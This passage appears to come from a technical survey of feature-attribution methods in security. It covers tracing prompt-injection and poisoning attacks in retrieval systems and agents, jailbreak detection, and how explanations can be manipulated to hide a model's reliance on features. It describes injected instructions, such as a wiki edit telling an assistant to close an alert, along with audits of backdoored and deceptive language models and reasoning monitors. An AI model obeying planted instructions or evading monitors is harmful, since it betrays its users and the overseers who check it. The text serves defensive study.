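Explanations of ordinary files could reveal the PDF detector's reliance on the number of letter-size boxes, even if nobody suspected it, because every PDF had a value for that feature and a reader could recognise from its name that it was irrelevant. A list of pixel scores, by contrast, has no label for a cue such as a blurred background. For a security model with named features, reading explanations of ordinary inputs is therefore a reasonable way to look for common cues, though it can't find a rare trigger. Because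 of the impossibility theorem, a low score would not rule out the model's reliance on a feature, so the team should query the model about any cue it suspects.

### Searching for the trigger directly

To discover an unseen trigger, a defender needs inputs they don't have. Feature synthesis creates such inputs, for example by adjusting a patch until it pushes many images into a chosen class. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing synthesis tools and two of their own on all 12 of their backdoors. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who tried to pick the real trigger from eight options.

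Guessing among the eight options would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best tools did much better, but no tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers. A defender would have a harder job, without a list of options that includes the right one. The researchers also aimed each tool at the class that the trigger produced. That advantage matters less for a login model, where an attacker almost certainly wants the login approved.

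A team may be able to find simple triggers in tabular data by testing known values, without synthesizing them. Suppose a company's logs contain 5,000 different browser strings. The team could insert each one into 100 risky logins and see which strings get them approved. This takes 500,000 queries, about as many as eight of the Kernel SHAP explanations in the 12-feature example. The search would find a trigger that consists of one known string and works on most logins, but it would miss a string that isn't on the list. Testing combinations of several features would quickly make the search too large.

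*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes recent audits of language models that had hidden objectives or behaved deceptively in response to a trigger. The auditors tried to find the cause by probing the models' behaviour, analysing data and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations down into features that are easier to interpret. The paper does not list input attribution among the tools used in these audits. This doesn't show that attribution would have failed, but an auditor using it would still have needed a prompt that set off the hidden behaviour.

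## Attributions for language models and agents

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will process. Suppose a security team uses an AI assistant that searches the company's wiki and logs for background on each alert, then recommends what to do. An intruder edits a wiki page to include an instruction to treat the account involved as safe. The assistant retrieves that page while processing an alert about the intrusion and recommends closing the alert.

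The investigator has an advantage over someone searching a model for a backdoor, because the assistant's records already contain the input that produced the bad output. The investigator still has to find the responsible page among perhaps fifty others. SHAP and LIME can in principle do this, but the team first has to decide what counts as a feature, what number to explain and how to remove part of a prompt.

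### Features, payoffs and deleted text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Treating each token as a feature gives the finest detail, but it produces strange perturbed inputs. For example, deleting "not" from "do not close this alert" reverses the instruction, and a text with half its words missing is as unrealistic as two packets carrying 40 megabytes.

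Most work on tracing attacks removes whole sentences or passages, which leaves text that still makes sense. But a malicious phrase may take up only a small part of a passage. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) argues that scoring whole documents gives harmless text too much weight, so it traces suspicious fragments down to individual characters.

The payoff also needs a definition, because the output is text and not a risk score. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, use the probability that the model produces its original output O when the prompt contains the instruction I and only some of the passages, R:

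$$v(R)=p(O\mid I,R)$$

This works best for short answers. The probability of a longer output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an output of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only about 0.005. Much of that number reflects the exact wording. Wang and colleagues suggest splitting a long output into separate statements and tracing each one.

For commercial models that don't provide these probabilities, the researchers generate a new output from each subset of passages and measure its similarity to the original with BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences. But "close the alert" and "do not close the alert" overlap heavily despite having opposite meanings. A security team could avoid this problem by choosing a payoff that matches its question, such as 1 if the assistant recommends closing the alert and 0 if it doesn't.

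With that payoff, the choice of method matters even when there are only two malicious passages. Each passage may be enough to produce the bad recommendation on its own, or both may be needed, as when one defines a phrase and the other contains an instruction to output it.

| Method | Either passage is enough | The output requires both |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage from the full prompt | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
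| Use one passage alone | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Removing one passage at a time is occlusion, which fails here for the same reason it failed on two redundant log entries. Only Shapley values credit both passages in both cases, which is the main argument for using them despite the computation they require.

### What a long prompt costs

According to SHAP's documentation, Kernel SHAP by default evaluates 2d + 2,048 samples for d features. A 1,000-token prompt therefore requires 2 × 1,000 + 2,048 = 4,048 model calls, assuming a single baseline such as a blank token. At one second per call, one explanation takes about 67 minutes.

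Even that is a small sample, with about four calls per token, because 1,000 tokens have 2^1000 possible subsets. Since version 0.47.0, the library has also kept only ten features by default, so at least 990 of the 1,000 tokens would score zero, whether or not they affected the output.

Using passages as features helps, but attribution is still slow for long prompts. Wang and colleagues split documents averaging about 11,000 words into 100-word passages and estimated Shapley values by adding the passages in five random orders. This took 7.6 minutes per output, and 68% of the passages it reported were malicious. With 20 orders, 95% were malicious, but each output took 31 minutes. On documents averaging 18,000 words, 20 orders took more than 70 minutes.

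TracLLM reduces the cost by searching through groups of passages. Suppose a prompt contains 200 passages and the investigator wants the five most important:

1. TracLLM divides the passages into eight groups of 25 and scores each group as if it were one feature.
2. It keeps the five groups with the highest scores and discards the rest.
3. It splits each remaining group in half and scores the new groups, repeating this until each group is a single passage.

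This takes about six rounds with at most ten groups in each, so the method never has to estimate Shapley values for 200 features at once. But it can discard a responsible passage if its group scores badly in any round.

TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions, then takes the highest score from three methods: Shapley, removing one group, and using one group alone. Its final scores therefore aren't Shapley values. If the output requires both of two passages, each contributes 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second. Averaging only the largest contributions gives each passage a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 even though the output's payoff is 1. Such scores are acceptable for locating a passage, but an investigator can't read them as shares of responsibility.

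### Exact Shapley values for a stand-in model

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repeated model calls in a different way. It explains one token of the response, such as a name or a number, by comparing it with every token in the supplied text.

It first stores a numerical representation of the words before each token in that text. It then finds the stored tokens whose preceding words most resemble those before the response token, and predicts the response token by a vote among them. The payoff is 1 if the vote gives the right token and 0 otherwise. For this kind of vote, an existing algorithm computes exact Shapley values without trying every subset.

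Suppose an assistant states that a login came from Oslo, and the two closest matches in the logs are "Oslo" and "Lima". If only the closest match counts and that is "Oslo", then "Oslo" scores 1 and "Lima" scores 0. If "Lima" is closer, "Oslo" contributes 1 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, so its average score is 0.5. "Lima" scores −0.5 because adding it second makes a correct result wrong.

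Xiao and colleagues report token-level accuracy 11–23% better than earlier methods on two benchmarks and a perfect score on a test of retrieving stored values. These tests measure how well the method finds the evidence for a statement, which is useful for checking an assistant's facts. But the Shapley values are exact only for the vote, and the language model may have produced "Oslo" for another reason.

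A more serious limit of the method for tracing attacks is that a token in the supplied text can get a positive score only if it is the same as the response token. If an injected instruction leads the assistant to answer "benign" but doesn't contain that word, none of its tokens can score above zero.

### Tracing an injected instruction

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. An attacker can plant instructions or false facts in the collection. Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on both attacks. For injected instructions, they inserted the same instruction five times at random positions in a long document. For false facts, they added five malicious passages per question to collections of millions of texts, from which the system retrieved 50 passages per question.

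Many of the same researchers then developed a faster method, *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025). It uses attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that control how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. AttnTrace runs the prompt and output through the model and, for each passage, averages the weights between the output and the passage's five most heavily weighted tokens. It repeats this for 30 random samples, each with 40% of the passages, and averages the results.

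The random samples help because attention weights must add up to 1, so ten equally relevant tokens can each get a weight of at most 0.1. A smaller sample usually contains fewer malicious passages, so each can get more weight.

The table compares the methods on one data set for each attack. Each method reports five passages, and precision and recall measure how well it identifies the malicious ones.

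| Method | Injected instructions: precision, recall | Time | False facts: precision, recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage | 17%, 13% | 192 s | 27%, 27% | 27 s |
| Use one passage alone | 94%, 77% | 4 s | 77%, 77% | 2 s |
| Shapley values | 68%, 55% | 456 s | 75%, 75% | 146 s |
| LIME | 72%, 60% | 411 s | 74%, 74% | 170 s |
| TracLLM | 94%, 77% | 404 s | 80%, 80% | 135 s |
| AttnTrace | 99%, 81% | 22 s | 95%, 95% | 8 s |

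In this table, testing each passage alone beat both SHAP and LIME on injected instructions and took about 1% of the time. The comparison favors that approach, though, because each malicious passage could produce the wrong answer on its own. When the wrong answer required two malicious passages together, testing passages alone found only 14% of the malicious ones in the injection test, while TracLLM found 95%. An investigator could sensibly start with the four-second test of single passages and try combinations if it finds nothing.

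The recall figures for injected instructions are misleadingly low because a list of five passages could not include all the malicious ones. The documents contained about six malicious passages on average, since an instruction can cross the boundary between two passages. When an attacker planted only one instruction, TracLLM's recall was 93%, but its precision was 24% because a list of five passages has to include several harmless ones.

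The investigator can check the list by removing the passages and running the assistant again. In a test with three injected instructions, the attack's success rate fell from 77% to 3% when the five passages TracLLM reported were removed. If the bad output remains, the investigator can repeat the search without those passages. With ten injected instructions, TracLLM needed an average of 2.11 runs.

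AttnTrace needs a model's attention weights, which providers of closed models don't share. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the prompts and outputs of GPT-5 and other closed models through a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. For GPT-5, AttnTrace's recall was 92%, and removing the passages it reported cut the attack success rate from 60% to zero. The attention weights come from Llama, so they aren't direct evidence of how GPT-5 used the text, but the removal test supports the result.

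The newspaper Nikkei found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers to obtain favourable AI-written reviews. In a test of this case, AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the passage with the hidden instruction first among the passages of an 18,350-word paper.

### Tests against attackers who expect a trace

The evidence on adaptive attackers is stronger for AttnTrace than for TracLLM. The TracLLM paper gives a proof that assumes the output appears exactly when the prompt contains all of a certain set of passages, or exactly when it contains at least one of them. If the investigator asks for at least as many passages as the set contains, TracLLM with exact Shapley values will find them all. This is because a group with none of these passages never changes the payoff and scores zero, while a group with any of them scores above zero.

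The proof's assumptions rule out features that raise the output in one context and lower it in another, as the VPN feature did when it scored zero. Passages in real prompts can behave this way. TracLLM also estimates Shapley values from a sample of joining orders, so the proof supports its design, but the method still needs to be tested.

Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace against an attack that automatically searched for wording that would produce the wrong answer while keeping the attention scores low. AttnTrace identified the malicious passage every time the attack succeeded, but each prompt contained only one such passage. In another test, the researchers spread an instruction over several passages, and recall ranged from 77% to 87% across three data sets. As with PASA, the method's developers also designed the attacks.

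A tracing method that succeeds against one adaptive attack may fail against others. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) introduces a tracing method called RAGOrigin and reports 99–100% detection accuracy against an adaptive prompt injection attack on two data sets. Wang and colleagues found that RAGOrigin performed about as well as AttnTrace on standard attacks but poorly when several passages acted together, because it scores each passage independently.

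### Why a trace isn't an alarm

A method that always reports five passages will do so even for a correct answer, so its report alone doesn't indicate a problem. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG systems, describes tracing as something defenders do after they have seen a misleading or unsafe output. A user, a fact-checking system or a separate detector has to flag that output first.

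*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes TRACE, which looks for tokens in the retrieved documents that have an unusual influence on the answer and doesn't need to know which answer the attacker wants. The paper reports better detection in less time than RAGForensics, which starts from a suspicious output, and proposes using TRACE in real time. Before doing so, a team would need to know how often it flags legitimate documents, because a document with the correct answer should also strongly influence the output.

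Recognising a misuse request is a different problem because there may be no malicious document. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Attributions could show which words made the model comply, but a defender who wants to stop the response before the user sees it can't wait for the thousands of model calls needed to compute them.

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, use a signal that takes much less computation: the probability of the most likely first token of the response. They add a short, encouraging instruction to the prompt, adjust how sharply the model's probabilities differ, and flag the prompt if the first token's probability is low. The detector uses no attributions. They use saliency, a form of attribution, only to analyse how the method works.

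Against one automated attack, the detector's AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 across six open models. The unadjusted probability was far less consistent, with an AUC of 0.89 on one model and 0.05 on another, where jailbreak prompts nearly always produced a more confident first token than harmless ones. As with the spread of attribution scores in altered images, the direction of the difference can reverse from one model to another. The six models belong to families that date from 2023, so a team would have to repeat the test on a current model.

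An attribution list would also not show what the person making a request wants and is allowed to do, which is the main question in deciding whether the request is misuse. It would show only which words affected the response. If "bypass" and "login" had the highest scores, the request could come from an intruder or from someone testing their own company's defences.

### Influence and permission in agents

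The same gap between influence and permission appears in agents, systems that use a language model to choose and carry out actions, often by calling tools such as a database search or an email program. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent defences that use attribution to decide whether an agent may act. *CausalArmor* (2026) compares how much the user's request and the untrusted outside text each support a proposed action. *AttriGuard* (2026) checks whether the agent would still make the same tool call if the outside text had less control over it.

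Suppose an analyst asks an agent to lock the account behind an alert. The request doesn't include the account's name, so the agent looks it up in a log. The agent can't lock the account without that log entry, so the entry gets a high attribution score. An injected instruction to lock the chief executive's account would also score highly. Outside text determines the action in both cases, but the analyst authorised only the first.

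Ahad and colleagues measured how much this matters with 24 matched cases. In each, they kept the action and the user's permission the same but moved one necessary value, such as an account number, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. They used two language models to compute a score like CausalArmor's, removing each source in turn. With both models, the harmless move made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases.

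The score contained some information about attacks, because unauthorised actions scored worse than authorised ones overall. However, the harmless move changed the score more, on average, than switching to an unauthorised action did. A threshold that produced no false alarms in the test missed most of the unauthorised actions.

This is strong evidence for the confusion, since the comparison changed only the source of the value. It's weaker evidence about CausalArmor as a product, because Ahad and colleagues had to rebuild the score from its published description, and 24 constructed cases can't show how often the problem occurs in deployment. In a separate set of 29 harmless decisions from benchmark tasks, the user's request provided most of the support in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the value, but in only 17% of cases where the agent had to look it up.

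In the matched cases, AttriGuard blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In a live test on 14 tasks where outside text conflicted with the user's request, it cut the rate of a chosen unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. An attribution-based defence can therefore prevent harm even if it is poor at distinguishing authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

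A team could also check permission directly. Before the agent locks an account, ordinary software could confirm that the account belongs to the alert the analyst named. This check doesn't depend on which text influenced the model, and it would accept the legitimate log lookup and reject an attempt to lock the chief executive's account.

### Why explaining one output doesn't explain a plan

An agent may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can affect every later one. Suppose an agent opens the altered wiki page at step 3 and records in its notes that an account is used only for testing. At step 12, it closes an alert about that account. An attribution for step 12 would probably give the note the highest score. By then the injected instruction may no longer be in the prompt, in which case no attribution method can score it.

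The investigator would also have to explain the note, and then whatever led to it. If the agent passed its conclusion to another agent, the investigator would have to trace that agent's messages too. For a run of 50 steps with long prompts, AttnTrace would take about 18 minutes at 22 seconds per step, and Shapley values would take more than six hours at 456 seconds per step. Someone would still have to connect the resulting 50 lists of passages.

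Tracing is much easier if the malicious text is still in the prompt when the agent takes the harmful action. Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on a healthcare agent that retrieved 50 records from its memory for each request, three of them malicious. In one attack, TracLLM found all three, and removing the records it reported cut the attack's success rate from 93% to zero.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared feature attributions with a review of complete agent runs. Each feature described a whole run, for example whether the agent chose the right tools or recovered from errors. The attributions showed which behaviours were associated with success across many runs, but they didn't reliably identify what had gone wrong in a particular run.

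For the review, a language model checked each run's record of actions, tool results and intermediate states against a list of possible faults. The model's input did not include whether the run had succeeded. Agents often lost track of the state of their task, and this fault appeared 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. The wiki example would be a case of it if a later log entry contradicted the note and the agent ignored that entry.

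The comparison computed attributions for features that summarized whole runs, so it doesn't test whether token or passage attributions at each step would help. The failures also came from ordinary customer-service and web tasks, not from attacks. But Chaduvula and colleagues argue that better scores wouldn't be enough, because explaining why an agent chose an action requires knowing which other actions were available, and a list of influential passages doesn't include them. The list also can't show that the agent failed to open a second log, because that omission leaves no output to explain.

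### Classifiers, probes and written reasoning

Developers also monitor language models by running trained classifiers, probing internal activations and examining the models' written reasoning. A classifier labels a prompt or response, for example as a request for malware. A probe is a small classifier that uses the internal activations the model already computes. Both can therefore run on every request, whereas perturbation-based attribution needs many extra model calls for each one.

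An agent's written reasoning can reveal things that attributions can't, such as an intention to search for passwords, stated several steps before the search. But Chaduvula and colleagues warn that a model's account of its reasoning can differ from what drives its behaviour, and recommend comparing each stated intention with the logged action. OpenAI reported that the monitorability of written reasoning had decreased in its model GPT-6 Astra, so a monitor that works on one model may be less useful on its successor.

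Attribution can make a detector more accurate by narrowing the text it examines. Wang and colleagues gave DataSentinel, which detects injected instructions, whole documents of about 11,000 words, and it flagged every clean one. When they gave it only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of clean documents and missed 0% to 21% of attacks, depending on the type of attack.

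If one document in 10,000 is hostile, as in the earlier examples, a false-positive rate of 6% would still mean that only about one alarm in 700 is real. AttnTrace also usually adds 10 to 20 seconds per output, while Wang and colleagues put the limit for real-time agents at a few seconds. Each of its 30 samples takes about a second or less, so running them in parallel could bring the delay within that limit, but each request would then need many more processors.

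## How explanations fail under deliberate manipulation, and the defences

Feature attributions can mislead by accident, as when random sampling reorders the list of features, but sometimes people want them to mislead. A vendor may want an auditor to overlook a rule that its detector uses. Someone who builds a phishing page may want an analyst to look at the wrong features. An attacker who can read a detector's explanations instead wants them to be accurate, because an accurate explanation shows what to change to avoid detection.

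The defences differ because the people who might manipulate or exploit explanations control different things. The vendor controls the model and often the background data, while the author of a phishing page controls only the page. An attacker who reads explanations may control only which login to try next.

### An owner who expects an audit

Suppose a company buys a login detector under a contract that forbids treating people differently because of their country. The company can't read the vendor's weights, so it audits the detector by computing SHAP scores from its outputs. Nearly every input in that audit is a perturbed copy that no customer would send, so the scores depend mostly on how the detector handles those copies.

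*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a classifier can base its decisions about real people on race while LIME and SHAP rank other features first. This is possible because both methods assume that a model treats perturbed inputs the way it treats real ones.

The Shapley formula shows how much this assumption matters, because it gives equal total weight to each possible number of features that join before the one it is scoring. If the detector has 20 features, the cases where country joins first and where it joins last each count for one twentieth of country's score. In both cases, the method compares two logins that differ only in country, and both could be real. The other 18 cases use mixtures of the explained login and a background login, and most of these mixtures resemble no real login.

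Suppose country changes the risk by 0.80 on realistic logins but has no effect on the mixtures. Its SHAP score is 0.80 × 2/20 = 0.08. Country would score 0.80 in a detector that used it the same way on every input, yet the two detectors would treat every customer identically. A completeness check wouldn't reveal this, because the missing 0.72 goes to the other 19 features and the total is still correct.

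The deception works only if the model can distinguish perturbed inputs from real ones. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on COMPAS, the data set about reoffending, and varied how accurately the model distinguished them. LIME resisted the deception until the F1 score for this task reached about 0.75, then failed quickly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.5, but more gradually.

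LIME's higher limit offers little protection because its perturbed inputs are easier to recognise. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) tested deceptive models on COMPAS and two other data sets. The models distinguished LIME's inputs from real records with 99% accuracy, compared with 71–85% for SHAP's. Mistakes work against the owner, because a model that mistakes a real person for a perturbed input applies the harmless rule to that person. On German Credit, a data set about loans, the model built to deceive SHAP departed from the hidden rule in about one real case in six.

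### Comparing perturbed inputs with real ones

An auditor can look for the same mismatch that makes the deception possible. If a model calls a perturbed login safe but calls the most similar real logins risky, it may be using a different rule for the perturbed one. Carmichael and Scheirer turn this into a test that needs only the model's final decisions:

1. The auditor collects real records, preferably ones the owner did not train on, and gets the model's decision on each.
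2. For each perturbed input, the auditor finds the 15 nearest real records and separates those with the same decision from those with a different one.
3. The auditor measures the distance to the farthest record in each group and computes a score:

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{different}}}{d_{\text{different}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

If the distances are 1 for the records with a different decision and 4 for those with the same one, the score is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A low score means the decision doesn't fit the model's decisions on similar real records. If none of the neighbours has the same decision, the score is 0.

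One low score proves little, because an honest model also has a decision boundary, and inputs near it have neighbours on both sides. The test therefore compares the scores of many perturbed inputs with those of real records that the auditor held back. The gap between the two sets of scores grows as low scores become more common among the perturbed inputs.

Carmichael and Scheirer tried this on the COMPAS, German Credit, and Communities and Crime data sets. Each model based its decisions on race or gender alone, with or without one or two harmless features to disguise this.

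| Data and explanation method | Gap, open model | Gap, deceptive models |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | 0.11 | 0.30 and 0.30 |
| German Credit, LIME | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Communities and Crime, LIME | 0.09 | 0.12 and 0.12 |
| COMPAS, SHAP | −0.02 | 0.20 and 0.25 |
| German Credit, SHAP | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime, SHAP | 0.00 | 0.13 and 0.12 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separates the deceptive models from the open ones. For LIME, the threshold must be between 0.11 and 0.12, and the gaps varied by about 0.01 or 0.02 between runs. The researchers could find this narrow range because they knew which models were deceptive. An auditor with one unfamiliar detector would not know where to set the threshold, so the LIME results are much weaker evidence than the perfect separation suggests. LIME's perturbed inputs are so far from real data that even an open model's decisions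 on them look strange.

The same scores can help repair an explanation. The auditor discards perturbed inputs with low scores, generates replacements, and runs LIME or SHAP on the inputs that pass. In most of the tests, this exposed the hidden feature again. In one test with LIME on Communities and Crime, the feature ranked second more often but did not return to first.

The method doesn't need much data. On COMPAS, the neighbour scores were almost as accurate with 10% of the records, and the gap stabilised after about 1,000 perturbed inputs. But an auditor still needs realistic records, which may be expensive to collect, and enough access to query the model.

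More seriously, Carmichael and Scheirer did not test owners who deceive only some of the time. Suppose the vendor hides its rule for one customer in a hundred. The gap is calculated from all the perturbed inputs together, so a deception that would raise it from −0.02 to 0.20 if applied to every customer would raise it by only about 0.002. The auditor could test customers separately, but would then need enough real records for each.

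Other researchers have tried to make the perturbed inputs more realistic, so that a model can't easily recognise them. Carmichael and Scheirer describe several such methods, including a version of LIME that follows constraints written by experts. This version reduces the deception but works only on discrete data. For network traffic, an expert could at least rule out impossible combinations of packets and bytes.

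An auditor who already suspects that the detector relies on country can skip the explanation and look for pairs of real logins that are alike except for their country. If the detector gives the two logins in a pair very different risk scores, country is affecting the score, however little weight SHAP gives it. Such pairs may be rare, though.

### What SHLIME changes

Chauhan and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of LIME and SHAP in a method called SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. In their tests on the COMPAS recidivism dataset, SHLIME's accuracy at exposing the deceptive model's bias stayed above 0.8 until that model's F1 score for recognising perturbed inputs reached about 0.75. The accuracy then declined more gradually than LIME's.

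Real attacks may fall outside that range. The deceptive models in the earlier tests recognised LIME's inputs with 99% accuracy, and although accuracy and F1 are different measures, a capable model owner could probably exceed an F1 of 0.75. Combining the two methods also doesn't remove their shared weakness, because both rely on perturbed inputs.

Multiplying the scores creates other problems. If LIME gives country 0.60 and SHAP gives it 0, the product is 0, so an owner who forces one method's score to 0 can hide the feature from the combined score. Two negative scores also produce a positive one. SHAP values can be negative, although Chauhan and colleagues chose multiplication partly because they took them to lie between 0 and 1. The products also don't add up to anything meaningful, so an analyst couldn't read them as shares of the risk.

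### Who chooses the background data

A model's owner can also mislead an auditor without changing the model. SHAP compares the input being explained with background data, so whoever supplies that data influences the scores.

In the earlier VPN detector example, suppose the auditor wants to explain a direct login from a new device, which has a risk of 0.85, and the vendor can supply either of two background logins.

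| Background login | Its risk | Device's score | Route's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN, known device | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| VPN, new device | 0.55 | 0 | 0.30 |

If the vendor supplies only background logins like the one in the second row, the device's attribution is zero. An auditor who checks whether those logins have typical risk scores will find nothing wrong, because both rows have the same risk. The test for deceptive models won't catch the manipulation either, because the detector is behaving normally.

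*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) showed that a company can cut a sensitive feature's score by up to 90% by choosing which background records to use. The auditor's statistical tests can miss this because they check only whether the sample's outputs are typical. In an example using income data, gender moved from the most negative score to sixth place. The auditor could recompute the scores with the standard SHAP library and get the same result, so a reproducible explanation can still be misleading.

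In the scenario that Laberge and colleagues describe, the auditor receives the model's outputs for everyone but full records for only a small sample, which the company selects. Limiting access to full records is a reasonable way to protect privacy, but the auditor could select the sample instead. The company would number its records and commit to the full list, and the auditor would then draw numbers at random. This would expose no more people's records than before. The company could still invent the whole data set, so the auditor would also need to compare it with some live traffic.

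### What a cryptographic proof can guarantee

The owner can also cheat when computing the explanation, for instance by using a different model, changing LIME's settings or rerunning LIME until it produces a convenient result. This last trick is easy because LIME's top features often change from run to run.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to rule out this kind of cheating while keeping the model secret. The owner first publishes a commitment, a string that reveals nothing about the model's weights but matches only those weights, so the owner can't change the model later without breaking the match. For each input, the customer then receives a prediction, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify that the owner did a calculation correctly without seeing the private numbers in it.

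The owner and the customer each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine LIME's perturbed inputs. Neither side can choose the inputs alone, so the owner can't keep trying new samples. The proof checks that the owner's linear fit is close enough to the best one, which takes less time than repeating LIME's search for the best fit.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three financial and census data sets with 14 to 23 features. With 300 perturbed inputs and a small neural network, creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a 64-processor server, without explicit parallel processing, and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. They also tested a version that first finds a nearby input where the model's decision changes and then explains that input. This version can give more meaningful explanations for inputs far from the decision boundary, but each proof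 took nearly five minutes.

These times would suit an audit or a disputed decision. One of the faster versions averaged 1.17 minutes per proof. At that rate, proofs for 1,000 alerts would take about 20 hours on the same server, and proofs for a million logins would take more than two years. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees, so a full-size detector would probably take considerably longer.

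Yadav and colleagues point out that an owner can also train a model to produce biased predictions and harmless-looking explanations, then commit to that model. Every proof would still be valid, because the proofs cover only how the explanations were computed. Ruling this out requires a separate proof of how the owner trained the model. Even a correctly trained model can have unstable or unfaithful LIME scores.

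### An attacker who alters the input

The author of a phishing page can change the page but not the detector or its background data. If the detector still raises an alert, a misleading explanation might lead an analyst to dismiss the alert or investigate the wrong thing.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how far SHAP scores move when someone alters the inputs to phishing and intrusion detectors. They used random forests and XGBoost, a library for gradient-boosted trees, and changed each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives XGBoost's accuracy, averaged over the sizes of change.

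| Data | No attack | Weaker attack | Stronger attack | Stability index, weaker attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 98.1% | 98.0% | 36.2% | 0.11 |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15) | 97.4% | 88.6% | 29.9% | 0.07 |
| IoT traffic (NF-ToN-IoT) | 99.8% | 97.3% | 46.0% | 0.16 |
| Encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021) | 99.9% | 99.7% | 43.8% | 0.06 |

The weaker attack hardly affected the phishing detector's decisions but still changed its SHAP scores, so an analyst might get a correct alert with an altered explanation. An attacker who can get past the detector, as in the stronger attack, doesn't need to manipulate the explanations.

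Rajhans and Khawarev calculate the stability index by dividing the average movement of the SHAP scores at each attack size by the movement at the largest size, averaging the results, and subtracting that average from 1. An index of 0.11 means that the scores moved, on average, 89% as far as they did under the largest attack. The index is easy to misread because it doesn't show whether that movement was large enough to affect an analyst. Scores that move from 0.001 to 0.002 as the attack grows can have the same index as scores that move from 0.1 to 0.2.

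Small alterations moved the scores almost as far as large ones, but they may not have been small in practice. Network features such as byte counts often have a few enormous values that inflate the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 90,000 bytes, the smallest change in the study, a thirtieth of that, is 3,000 bytes. That would be a major change to a connection that normally carries 500 bytes. The attacks also changed each feature independently of the others, so some altered records may be impossible. This is less of a concern for phishing, where the attacker writes the page and controls most of its features.

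XGBoost had a lower stability index than the random forest on all four data sets under the weaker attack. With different random seeds, this order held in all five runs on only one data set, and in three of five on another. The order reversed on encrypted traffic under the stronger attack. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the reversal to the index, since XGBoost's scores moved about ten times as far as the random forest's. But they also note that XGBoost's scores are in log-odds and the random forest's are in probabilities, so the raw movements aren't comparable either. The study gives good evidence that explanations can change while decisions stay the same, but much weaker evidence that random forests have steadier explanations.

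### SHAP and LIME on botnet traffic

A comparison of SHAP and LIME on botnet traffic shows why stability alone is a poor goal. *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (Munilla and Khammas, 2026) tested both on three data sets using DeepFool, an attack that seeks the smallest change needed to flip a verdict. The table shows the average share of top-ten features that stayed in the top ten after the attack, over 100 samples per data set.

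| Data | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 80% | 85% |
| N-BaIoT | 32% | 43% |
| BoT-IoT | 45% | 85% |

LIME's lists were steadier on all three. But DeepFool is designed to change the model's decision, and the explanation should change when the decision does. If a detector stops classifying a connection as an attack and LIME still lists nearly the same features, the analyst may learn little about what changed. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) draws this distinction and uses a more suitable test of stability. It alters only selected traffic features and keeps a change only if the predicted class stays the same and the model's confidence moves by no more than 0.05.

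The percentages also depend on the number of features. N-BaIoT has 115, so two random top-ten lists would share less than one feature on average. With 20 features, they would share five. A fair comparison would also include repeated explanations of unaltered inputs, since LIME and Kernel SHAP can produce different lists for the same input.

SHAP did better than LIME on what Munilla and Khammas call completeness, the share of samples in which at least one of the top features was among those that DeepFool changed. This measure is unrelated to whether the scores add up. The overlap between top features and changed features grew with the size of the change. This suggests that SHAP was better at finding the features to which the decision was sensitive.

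By the measure's published definition, the curves should be flat after the first step, but the study describes gradual increases. The researchers scaled the same alteration from zero to full strength. A feature that changes at full strength also changes at one tenth of it, so the set of changed features should be the same at every strength above zero. The researchers may have ignored changes below some minimum size, but without knowing that size it is hard to tell how much of SHAP's advantage is real.

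Another test added a meaningless feature to the training data. After the attack, LIME ranked this feature at or near the top, while SHAP kept more of the original features. LIME may have correctly exposed a fault in the model, which was trained on the added feature and may have learned to use it. Changing that feature alone and checking the output would show whether the model relies on it.

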